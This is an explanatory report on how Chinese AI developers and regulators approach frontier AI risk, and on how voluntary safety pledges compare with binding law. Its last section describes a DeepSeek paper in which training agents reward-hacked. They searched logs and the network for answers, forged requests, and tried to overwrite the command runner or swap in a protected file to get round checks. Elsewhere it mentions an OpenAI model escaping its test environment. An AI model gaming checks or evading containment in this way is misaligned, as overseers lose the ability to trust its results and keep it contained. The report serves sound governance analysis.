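# Chinese AI developers on regulating frontier AI: what their leaders say, what they have pledged, and what the law requires

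## The companies, the regulators and the Chinese word for safety

Frontier AI is general-purpose artificial intelligence that is among the most capable of its time. American and Chinese companies build most of it. Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, let anyone download many of their best models. China already has binding rules for public chatbots. In September 2026 several heads of American AI companies called for slower development, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". Later that month, according to the White House, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue on superintelligence (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The views of the Chinese companies themselves are harder to establish, partly because foreign commentary often quotes officials, state media and professors as if they spoke for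 industry.

### The developers

A developer is a company that trains its own large models rather than building products on another company's. In the United States, three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete at the frontier. Gul points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) that dozens of companies in China produce competitive models.

Five of them are large technology firms with other businesses to protect. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud service, ByteDance owns TikTok, Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and Baidu runs a search engine and a fleet of driverless taxis. Huawei makes phones and telecoms equipment. It also sells Ascend chips, cloud services and software tools that other developers can use in place of Nvidia's. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes this role in detail.

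The start-ups' main business is their models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Z.ai, which many sources still call Zhipu, its Chinese name, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) profiled the founders of the best-known start-ups: Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Tang Jie of Z.ai and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. MiniMax and StepFun get less attention abroad, although a MiniMax model was the highest-ranked Chinese model in December 2026.

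The table's last column is about weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model closed, or publish them so that anyone can download, modify and run the model. A fully open-source model also includes its code and training data. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, draw these distinctions and observe that the top American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese models are mostly open.

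| Company | Founder or chief executive | Main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive from 2023 | Qwen | Mostly open; some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max (2025), closed |
| ByteDance | Liang Rubo, chief executive from 2021 | Doubao; Seedance for video | Mostly closed; a smaller open model, Seed-OSS, in 2025 |
| Tencent | Ma Huateng, co-founder | Hunyuan | Several open models since 2024 |
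| Baidu | Robin Li, co-founder | Ernie | Ernie 4.5 open since 2025 |
| Huawei | Ren Zhengfei, founder | Pangu | Some open models since 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | DeepSeek V and R series | Open |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder | Kimi | Open, sometimes after a delay |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Tang Jie, founder | GLM | Mostly open |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder | MiniMax M series | Open for M1 and M2 (2025) |
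| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, founder | Step | Open for Step 3 (2025) |

Chinese companies besides these ten develop AI models. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips, and reached the top of a ranking within weeks. A pledge that only the famous companies sign therefore leaves out developers that can rise this quickly.

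Publishing a model's weights directly affects safety. A developer that hosts a model can filter and check what goes in and what comes out, but these guardrails do not come with downloaded weights. The British government's AI Security Institute notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can also remove the safeguards inside the model, and that the developer cannot recall it. Defenders of open release worry more about who would otherwise hold the technology. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wants the most advanced AI to reach everyone openly and cheaply, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (blog post translated in Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026).

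### How far behind the American frontier

On 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The figures come from *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. In January the gap was 4 points.

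The gap widened partly because the index changed. The new version gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks in which a model works through many steps on its own, and Chinese models are weaker there. But Huxiu attributes the latest increase, from 12 points to 18, to a run of American releases. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

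*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily on 9 October, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. On the December index, the gap is more than a quarter of the leader's score. The two figures may not come from the same test, but the December one is the better guide to the end of 2026 because it includes the American models released in the autumn.

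Index points do not convert into months, but there are estimates in months for one dangerous skill, hacking. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it found the gap broadly unchanged. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October and whose weights followed in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three simulated networks that AISI uses for attack tests. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar estimate, placing the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A lag of about half a year is therefore well supported for hacking, but it would be a mistake to assume the same lag for every other ability.

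The lag could grow. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), about 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting computers abroad, but new American rules restrict this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses that access altogether. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

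### The dangers under discussion

Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from a highly capable model, for example through cyberattacks on power grids, help with biological weapons, or loss of control. Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Xi used the term about AI in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the industry's main annual gathering in China. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, identifies this as his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. According to the commentary, this may point to flaws in the models themselves, but neither the speech nor other policy signals show that the leadership shares safety researchers' worry about systems that pursue goals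 of their own.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. American writers usually picture this happening quickly and entirely in software. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), finds that Chinese scientists expect a slower process in which machines learn from robots and the physical world. Qian connects these views to each country's resources, since America has many chips and China has a deep robotics supply chain. Not all the companies fit this pattern. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

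### The authorities

According to an official slogan, the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. To Yu, the stage means power stations, data centres, chip subsidies and university places, for which provinces and cities compete. Several authorities share supervision of the companies. Lee divides these authorities into those that care most about control and those that care most about speed, but warns that the fit is imperfect.

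Chatbot developers deal first with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a Communist Party organ that oversees content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media. It is chiefly concerned with the content that models produce for the public. Lee judges that Chinese developers worry more about losing their business over politically sensitive output than about models' future capabilities.

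The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence service and works against foreign spies and domestic political threats. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk (also reported in Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use fabricated video and automated accounts to inflame public opinion, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed firmer Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing development.

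Two economic bodies, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning commission) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), push for faster adoption of AI. They carry out the "AI+" programme, a plan to put AI into as many industries as possible. Its target is for the use of AI agents and intelligent devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. MIIT also has a role in regulating AI, having issued the labelling rules jointly with the CAC.

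The Ministry of Science and Technology is closer to the researchers who study extreme risks. It and other bodies issued trial rules for the ethics review of research. Lee places two others in the same circle: academics who have joined international safety statements, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute with its own framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Lee considers this circle far weaker than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Its members do not speak for the companies, although their statements are the easiest for foreign readers to find.

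Two other bodies write most of the documents that explicitly mention frontier risks. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and drew up the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose latest version covers loss of control and biological misuse. TC260 can issue recommendations but not penalties. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) is an industry association with a secretariat at a research institute under MIIT. It coordinated the main domestic safety pledge but cannot fine companies that break the pledge.

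### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually separate AI safety, the prevention of accidents and unintended behaviour, from AI security, the defence against attackers. Chinese has one ordinary word for both, *anquan* (安全), which also covers public order and the security of the state. The word appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security and in the title of TC260's AI framework, where TC260 translates it as "safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from the Chinese government's.

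In July 2024, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Party's Central Committee called for a 人工智能安全监管制度, literally an "AI *anquan* supervision system". This could be a call for a regulator that keeps AI from hurting people, if *anquan* is translated as "safety", or an instruction to protect the state from hostile uses of AI, including subversive content, if it is translated as "security". Both readings are grammatical, but the context helps. The phrase appears in a section on public security and public safety, and a specialist interviewed by China Media Project took it to mean public safety rather than the policing of content, the first such mention in so senior a document.

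Company statements need the same careful reading. An executive who promises more work on *anquan* may mean filtering political content, protecting customers' data or researching loss of control, and only the surrounding text shows which. Lee similarly asks whose control Xi means when he calls for keeping AI under "human control".

### Control against speed

Lee, who writes for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, concludes that the United States and China are debating different trade-offs. Americans argue about safety versus speed, or how fast capabilities should advance compared with the ability to test and secure them. In China, the main argument is about control versus speed. Control means the Party's command over information, data and social order, while speed refers largely to how quickly factories, offices and households adopt AI, more than to how quickly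 the best model improves. A government can therefore regulate chatbots strictly while pushing for rapid AI adoption.

The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report that first appeared in *The New York Times*, supports the same conclusion. Beijing would probably respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. The government's confidence in its power to do this gives it less reason to fear losing control of AI.

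Samm Sacks of the think tank New America disputes a cruder version of the contrast, in which Americans protect humanity and China protects only the Party. Sacks (2026), in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, grants that censorship is central to Chinese AI regulation. But Sacks points to a September 2026 report on frontier risks, linked to the CAC, that one could mistake for a Western safety memo. The report covers risks from attacks on hospitals and power supplies to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommends tests before release. Sacks does not name Lee, who concedes that Chinese policy covers such risks. They differ on how much weight to give the documents, which Sacks reads as a sign of serious concern, while Lee asks which institutions have the power to act on them.

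A later article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, supports Sacks's side. In November 2026 *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, but adds that the article does not call for slowing down. Lee's account of Chinese priorities therefore mostly holds, though the fear of losing control of AI itself now has a place in Party writing that it did not have before.

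Neither side of this dispute bases its case mainly on what companies do. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that the industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, one of the experts Thompson interviewed, argues that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American companies' work on alignment and security.

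## When a statement becomes a commitment, and when a commitment is enforced

A chief executive's remark, a signed pledge and a legal duty differ in whom they bind and in what happens to a company that acts otherwise, though news reports often present all three as the company's "position" on AI safety. The form of a statement shows whom it binds, but it is a poor guide to enforcement, because some laws go unenforced and breaking some informal promises harms the company.

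### Five grades of statement

| Grade | Whom it binds | To whom | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Nobody | Nobody | Embarrassment at most |
| Pledge | The companies that sign | One another, the public and often a host government | Loss of reputation, or expulsion from the group |
| Company risk policy | The company that writes it | Its board, its staff and the public | Criticism; a legal penalty only where a law makes companies follow their own policies |
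| Official guidance | Nobody in law, though it addresses a whole industry | The authority that issued it | No penalty, but perhaps closer scrutiny |
| Binding rule | Every company within its scope | The state, and sometimes people who suffer harm | Fines, orders to stop, loss of a licence or damages |

An executive who calls for regulation in an interview is giving an opinion, which is the company's view only if the company has adopted it. A pledge is a public promise by several companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) studies an early example, eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. A company risk policy sets out how one developer will assess dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published such policies after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and *Evaluating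 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores them all.

Guidance sets out what an authority expects of companies but does not require them to do it. An example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. The European Union's AI Act is binding, since authorities can punish breaches of it.

Legal scholars use the term "soft law" for rules and promises that lack full legal force. A text can be soft because it creates no legal duty, because its wording is vague, or because no court or other third party has the power to interpret and apply it. A legally binding treaty can therefore still be soft. Governments often prefer soft law because they can agree on it sooner, give up less control and revise it as they learn. AI companies have similar reasons to prefer it, as their technology changes every few months.

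They give up credibility. A commitment is credible if others can expect the promiser to keep it once doing so requires a large sacrifice. A promise to hold back dangerous models requires little sacrifice from an AI company until it has such a model and a rival is about to release one.

### One promise in five forms

Suppose the head of an AI company tells an interviewer, "We will not release a model that could help build a biological weapon." The speaker has not said how much help is too much, and even a biology textbook could help. Nor has the speaker defined "release", which might mean selling access, publishing the weights or letting the company's own staff use the model. The speaker can also say something different a month later, and nobody has the standing to object.

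When companies turn the statement into a signed pledge, they usually add a condition. In Seoul they pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This goes further than the statement in the interview because it covers development as well as release. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, so two of them could treat the same model differently without either breaking the pledge.

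In a risk policy, the company has to say where its threshold lies. For example, it might promise to withhold any model that, in a controlled trial, lets people with basic laboratory training complete steps towards a known pathogen that they could not complete with a search engine. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. This test is much narrower than whether a model "could help", because Meta's model may no longer meet it if a rival's model already gives the same help.

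A standards body might then recommend that every developer run the same test and hold back models above a common threshold. Companies could no longer rely on their own definitions. They could still ignore the recommendation, but customers, insurers and judges might ask why.

A legislature could make the standard compulsory by banning release above the threshold, naming a laboratory to run the trial and setting a fine. California instead passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which since January 2026 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If such a developer includes the sentence about biological weapons in its framework, that sentence gains legal force even though legislators didn't write it.

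### Five tests of enforcement

A commitment is more than words to the extent that it meets these tests:

1. It names an act that outsiders can see the company do or fail to do.
2. It fixes in advance the event that triggers the act.
3. Someone other than the promiser checks.
4. A breach costs the promiser something.
5. The promiser cannot change the terms alone.

If a promise does not name an observable act, even a fair-minded critic cannot say whether the company has kept it. In the White House commitments, companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams. To score such promises, Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria. Two of them separately judged 480 items and agreed on about three quarters. Unclear wording was a main source of disagreement. One argument for vague promises is that the acts easiest to observe may be the wrong ones. A company can run every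 test it named while a danger that nobody listed develops elsewhere. Nine of the twelve current policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on looking for unknown risks. But a company can make the search itself observable, for example by promising to publish a review of new dangers every six months.

The trigger matters because a company that waits to see its new model before deciding what counts as too dangerous will decide when it has the most to lose by stopping. All twelve companies in the same study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Google DeepMind's policy once gave a doubling of the pace of research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but a later version dropped the number.

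Developers can game a precise trigger by tuning a model or choosing its tests so that the result falls just below the threshold, and a sufficiently capable model might hide an ability during testing. But a trigger can also apply when it is uncertain whether a model has a dangerous ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its coming Astra model and slowed work on it. If a developer must show that a danger is absent, it cannot avoid the trigger by running weak tests.

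The case for outside checks comes largely from the chemical industry. American chemical companies created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members adopted more than 100 management practices but assessed their own progress. King and Lenox describe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* how such a programme can become a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike, so the bad ones enjoy the group's reputation. They propose sanctions from "informed outsiders", who need independence and enough information to judge.

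Confidential inspection remains possible despite two objections AI companies can raise: that they understand their models better than any inspector, and that publishing their security arrangements would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept the second point. They relied on public documents, so secrecy may partly explain why 11 of the 16 companies they assessed scored zero for protecting model weights. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes California's approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, but gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. Voluntary policies rarely go that far. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored had no internal audit, and Anthropic's outside reviewers were to check procedures rather than results.

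Responsible Care also shows what happens when a breach has few consequences. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none. Using figures on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than other chemical companies. In one set of estimates members improved more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. The safer conclusion is that membership did not help. The programme's wider effect is less clear, because companies outside it improved faster after it began. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn critics' attention to those companies.

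How strongly this evidence counts against voluntary promises depends on how much informal pressure can do. Chemical executives had to face their peers at meetings where a poor record could embarrass them, and the association considered shame its most effective tool, but it was evidently not enough. An informal call from a regulator carries more weight if the same regulator can delay a licence or order an inspection. The nuclear industry's own safety institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a research review from the Tuck School of Business, likewise finds that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. A vague promise can therefore have force, but that force comes from someone with power over the company.

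The last test rules out commitments that a company drops when they become inconvenient. Between February and August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several parts of its policy and dropped a promise of outside testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind revised its policy to let it consider how little risk a model would add to what competitors had already released. Stelling and colleagues caution that companies may have changed their documents without changing their practice. But they found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had learned something or were backing away from their commitments.

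Anthropic explained at length why it removed its promise to pause unilaterally. There is a serious argument for letting companies change their own commitments. A company that discovers its threshold measures the wrong thing should correct it, and one that pauses while rivals continue may lose business without making anyone safer. But if every company may match the least careful competitor, standards across the industry can gradually fall. The test allows terms to change if someone else consents, whether fellow signatories, an independent board or a regulator. The Tuck review lists a forum for negotiating new rules among the features of successful programmes.

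### How AI companies have kept voluntary promises

Researchers have checked whether companies outside China kept some of their voluntary promises. Wang and colleagues found evidence that, by the end of 2024, the average company that signed the White House commitments had done 53% of what the researchers checked for. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple, which joined last, 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed two months later. Both groups had more than a year to act, so the researchers suspect that the early signers already worked in the ways the commitments described. A high score may therefore be weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

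The companies' written policies are weaker than the White House results might suggest. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores compare written commitments with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. Comparing the AI companies with each other is more informative. A policy that copied the best clause from each of the twelve would score 54%, so not knowing what to write isn't the main obstacle.

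The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has outside experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 report concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Based on this finding, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raised the concern that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

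OpenAI's conduct in the following weeks complicates that account. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as a second reason early evidence that Astra might cross the "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework. In September OpenAI also withheld a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026).

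These were expensive decisions, and at least the first followed a threshold that OpenAI had set beforehand, so voluntary policies can influence what a company does. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and decided when to resume. In early September it released the first Astra model, which it had itself rated "critical" for hacking. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have followed its policy under stronger commercial pressure.

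### Hard cases

Some guidance is compulsory in practice. If officials will not approve a product until its maker has followed a recommended standard, the maker has little choice but to follow it. The EU has partly formalized this approach. Developers of the most capable models can sign a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, but those that don't sign must still meet the act's requirements.

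It is best to classify such a document as guidance and record separately how officials use it. Its legal form matters because an unwritten demand is hard to appeal against, and officials can introduce or drop one quietly. The useful evidence is what happened to companies that ignored the document. If they received approval as quickly as companies that followed it, the guidance was optional.

Companies and claimants can also use a voluntary policy in court. King and Lenox mention that after an accident, a company can point to its membership of an industry programme as proof that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. A claimant can cite the company's written policy to argue that it knew what precautions it should have taken. The policy can then expose the company to liability it may never have intended. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise the company to promise less, or to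 replace "will" with "may".

SB 53 strengthens this incentive by exposing developers to fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the two main releases under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project that framework does not cover loss of control. Because OpenAI had promised an observable act with a clear trigger, outsiders could notice the omission within months. It is less certain what a court would count as a violation.

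A well-drafted law may still miss the event people most want it to prevent. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American think tank AEI. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law, SB 53, did not cover the OpenAI hack that became public that summer. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before he signed SB 53, and state senator Scott Wiener called that veto a mistake.

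A law that covers the conduct but nobody applies is harder to judge. The absence of fines may mean that the authority is neglecting the law, or that companies obey because they expect it to act. Even an unused law differs from a pledge, because an authority can suddenly start enforcing it against a company that has fallen out of favour. How the authority responds to a publicly visible breach is more informative than the number of fines. If California investigates the missing risk tiers, other developers will check their own frameworks, but they will have less reason to do so if it lets several more releases pass without comment.

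## What company leaders have said about the dangers of AI and the need for rules

Between November 2025 and the autumn of 2026, four people from three Chinese developers made statements relevant to the dangers of advanced AI. Such statements are not binding, but they can show whether a company's leaders see a danger and whom they expect to deal with it.

| Speaker | Occasion | View of the danger | What should be done |
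|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Deli, senior researcher at DeepSeek | Conference panel in Wuzhen, November 2025 | AI could take over the rest of human work in 10 to 20 years | Technology companies should act as a "defender" |
| Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek | Private talk to investors, 20 May 2026, leaked in July | None given | None given |
| Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai | Internal memo, reported on 12 July 2026 | Technological barriers do not bring real safety | Broad access, sharing and oversight |
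| Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei | Remarks that Reuters reported, autumn 2026 | Chinese AI may be too far behind to meet the risks Americans discuss | Perhaps faster development, with some balance |

In their reported statements, none of the four leaders called for binding rules on frontier AI, asked for narrower rules against a specific harm such as deepfakes or fraud, or argued that existing law was enough. Only Chen described a grave danger, and he looked to companies rather than lawmakers to address it. Xu came closest to the view that rules should wait for development, but he was reported as discussing the pace of development, not regulation.

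Four people are too small a sample to support firm conclusions about an industry. The count leaves out Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Yan Junjie of MiniMax, Zhang Peng of Z.ai, Eddie Wu and Joe Tsai of Alibaba, Ma Huateng of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu, the heads of ByteDance, Zhou Hongyi of 360, Lei Jun of Xiaomi and Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek. Their omission does not show that they have no view. The count also leaves out proposals by executives who sit in the national legislature or its advisory body. These executives can ask for a particular law, so their proposals would be better evidence of what companies want from lawmakers than remarks made on stage.

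### Chen Deli on jobs

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. Its only public appearance in the following months was Liang's televised meeting with Xi Jinping in February, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. In November it sent Chen to the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in the eastern city of Wuzhen, where he shared a stage with the chief executives of five other technology companies.

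In Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* of the panel, where he appears as Victor Chen, he begins by saying that DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and that the company believes in sharing its technology openly. He was then asked about DeepSeek's success and how its open approach would help AI to progress. Chen answered that AI could help greatly in the short term but might threaten jobs within five to ten years, as it became good enough to do some of people's work. Over 10 to 20 years it could take over the rest, and society would face "a massive challenge". He said he was very positive about the technology but negative about its likely effect on society.

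Chen wanted AI companies to be aware of these risks and to act as a "defender". According to DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*, which drew on two other news outlets, this included publicly disclosing which professions were likely to disappear. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published such a list. But Chen was speaking about what the industry should do, and the reports don't mention any promise by DeepSeek to publish a list or any request for a law requiring companies to do so.

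The danger Chen described also differs from the ones in most frontier safety policies. AI could put many people out of work even if it functions exactly as its makers intend and nobody misuses it, so a test for hacking skills or loss of control would not detect the problem. If Chen is right, the remedies are mostly employment law, taxes and welfare, which an AI company cannot provide.

### Liang Wenfeng's talk to investors

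Liang rarely speaks in public, so a leaked talk to potential investors attracted great interest in July 2026. He had given it on 20 May, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*, and it lasted almost four hours. Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not confirm the text's authenticity. A Chinese transcript that circulated online opens with the same caution.

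The text is probably genuine in substance. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had suspended a funding round days after the remarks spread (Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*), which would be strange if the remarks were invented. Individual sentences are less reliable because the transcript is garbled in places. Other versions, including a bilingual one from the newsletter Sinocism, do not corroborate the text because they are copies of the same leak.

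Liang's favourite word in the talk is "restraint" (*kezhi*, 克制). He used it about money, rather than about holding back dangerous models, as a reader who has followed the American debate might expect. He argued that AI could come to account for a tenth or more of humanity's economic output, and that any company that tried to keep a large part of that for itself would lose to a rival willing to take less. DeepSeek therefore set its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months, though it could have charged more. It also chose not to compete with larger companies for users, and it published its models as part of the same restraint.

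Liang said he expected DeepSeek to keep publishing its models, probably including its strongest, because he saw no benefit in keeping those closed. He was willing to tell competitors how to reproduce the company's work if they could not do so themselves. He argued that openness holds the staff together, wins goodwill and costs little revenue, since others cannot run the models as cheaply. He did not consider whether someone might misuse a powerful open model.

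Liang also said that the next obstacle to AGI was continual learning, the ability to keep learning as a new employee does in the first two months of a job. In his view, AI that could do this would be able to replace people everywhere, and recursive self-improvement would follow. He said people call this point a "singularity" out of habit, but he expected a long, gradual process. Robots that do housework and care for the old would come later. He recommended this order partly because the models could by then do much of the development themselves, which would spare his staff overtime.

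Liang treated the replacement of human workers as a milestone, though Chen had called it a threat to society six months earlier. The "biggest risk" Liang spoke of was that key employees might leave. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leaked minutes, notes that the dangers of AGI "never come up" in the conversation and suggests that Liang may worry less about them.

That is a reasonable guess, and his belief in gradual change supports it. Someone who expects self-improving AI to develop slowly will expect time to notice problems and correct them. But Liang was also asking investors for money, and their questions were mostly about chips, revenue and competition. Danger was not part of how he presented the company to them, but he may still think about it.

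### What "untrustworthy" means in the DeepSeek paper

In September 2026 DeepSeek published a technical paper with about 130 authors, with Liang listed last. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites it as proof that Chinese companies know about the dangers of agents, which are models that carry out many steps on a computer, such as running commands and editing files. Thorbecke describes the paper as a blunt warning that agent behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

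*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer system on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. DeepSeek trains them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task, software scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, so that mistakes stay inside it. A single unit of the system, with around 160 machines, runs about 3 million sandboxes a day.

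Huang and colleagues list seven features of this work that shaped their design. Most concern capacity, such as sudden bursts of requests and sandboxes that have to stay alive for a long time. The sixth is "Agent execution is untrustworthy." They explain that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or interfere with parts of the system, and so disrupt other work on the same machines. "Untrustworthy" here describes what happens when DeepSeek's computers carry out an agent's commands. Engineers ordinarily assume much the same about any program whose origin they do not know, and Huang and colleagues propose tighter access control as the remedy.

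Some agents looked for the answers to their tasks instead of working them out. They searched log files for leftover answers, scanned the network for finished solutions, and tried to send forged user requests. Others tried to overwrite the program that runs commands so that they could get around checks. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to swap the contents of a protected file into one it could open. The attempt damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.

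Other failures were accidents. One agent searched every file on its machine for a piece of text, which triggered a bug and crashed the operating system. Another ran the commands for a practice cyberattack in its own sandbox instead of sending them to the target. A third started a command whose output never ends, and the recording grew to tens of gigabytes.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Huang and colleagues cite a 2016 safety paper on the subject whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. An agent that looks for a way around a new restriction resembles, on a small scale, what people who study loss of control fear from more capable systems. The agents in the paper were trying to get test answers, and nothing suggests that they tried to escape DeepSeek's control for any other purpose.

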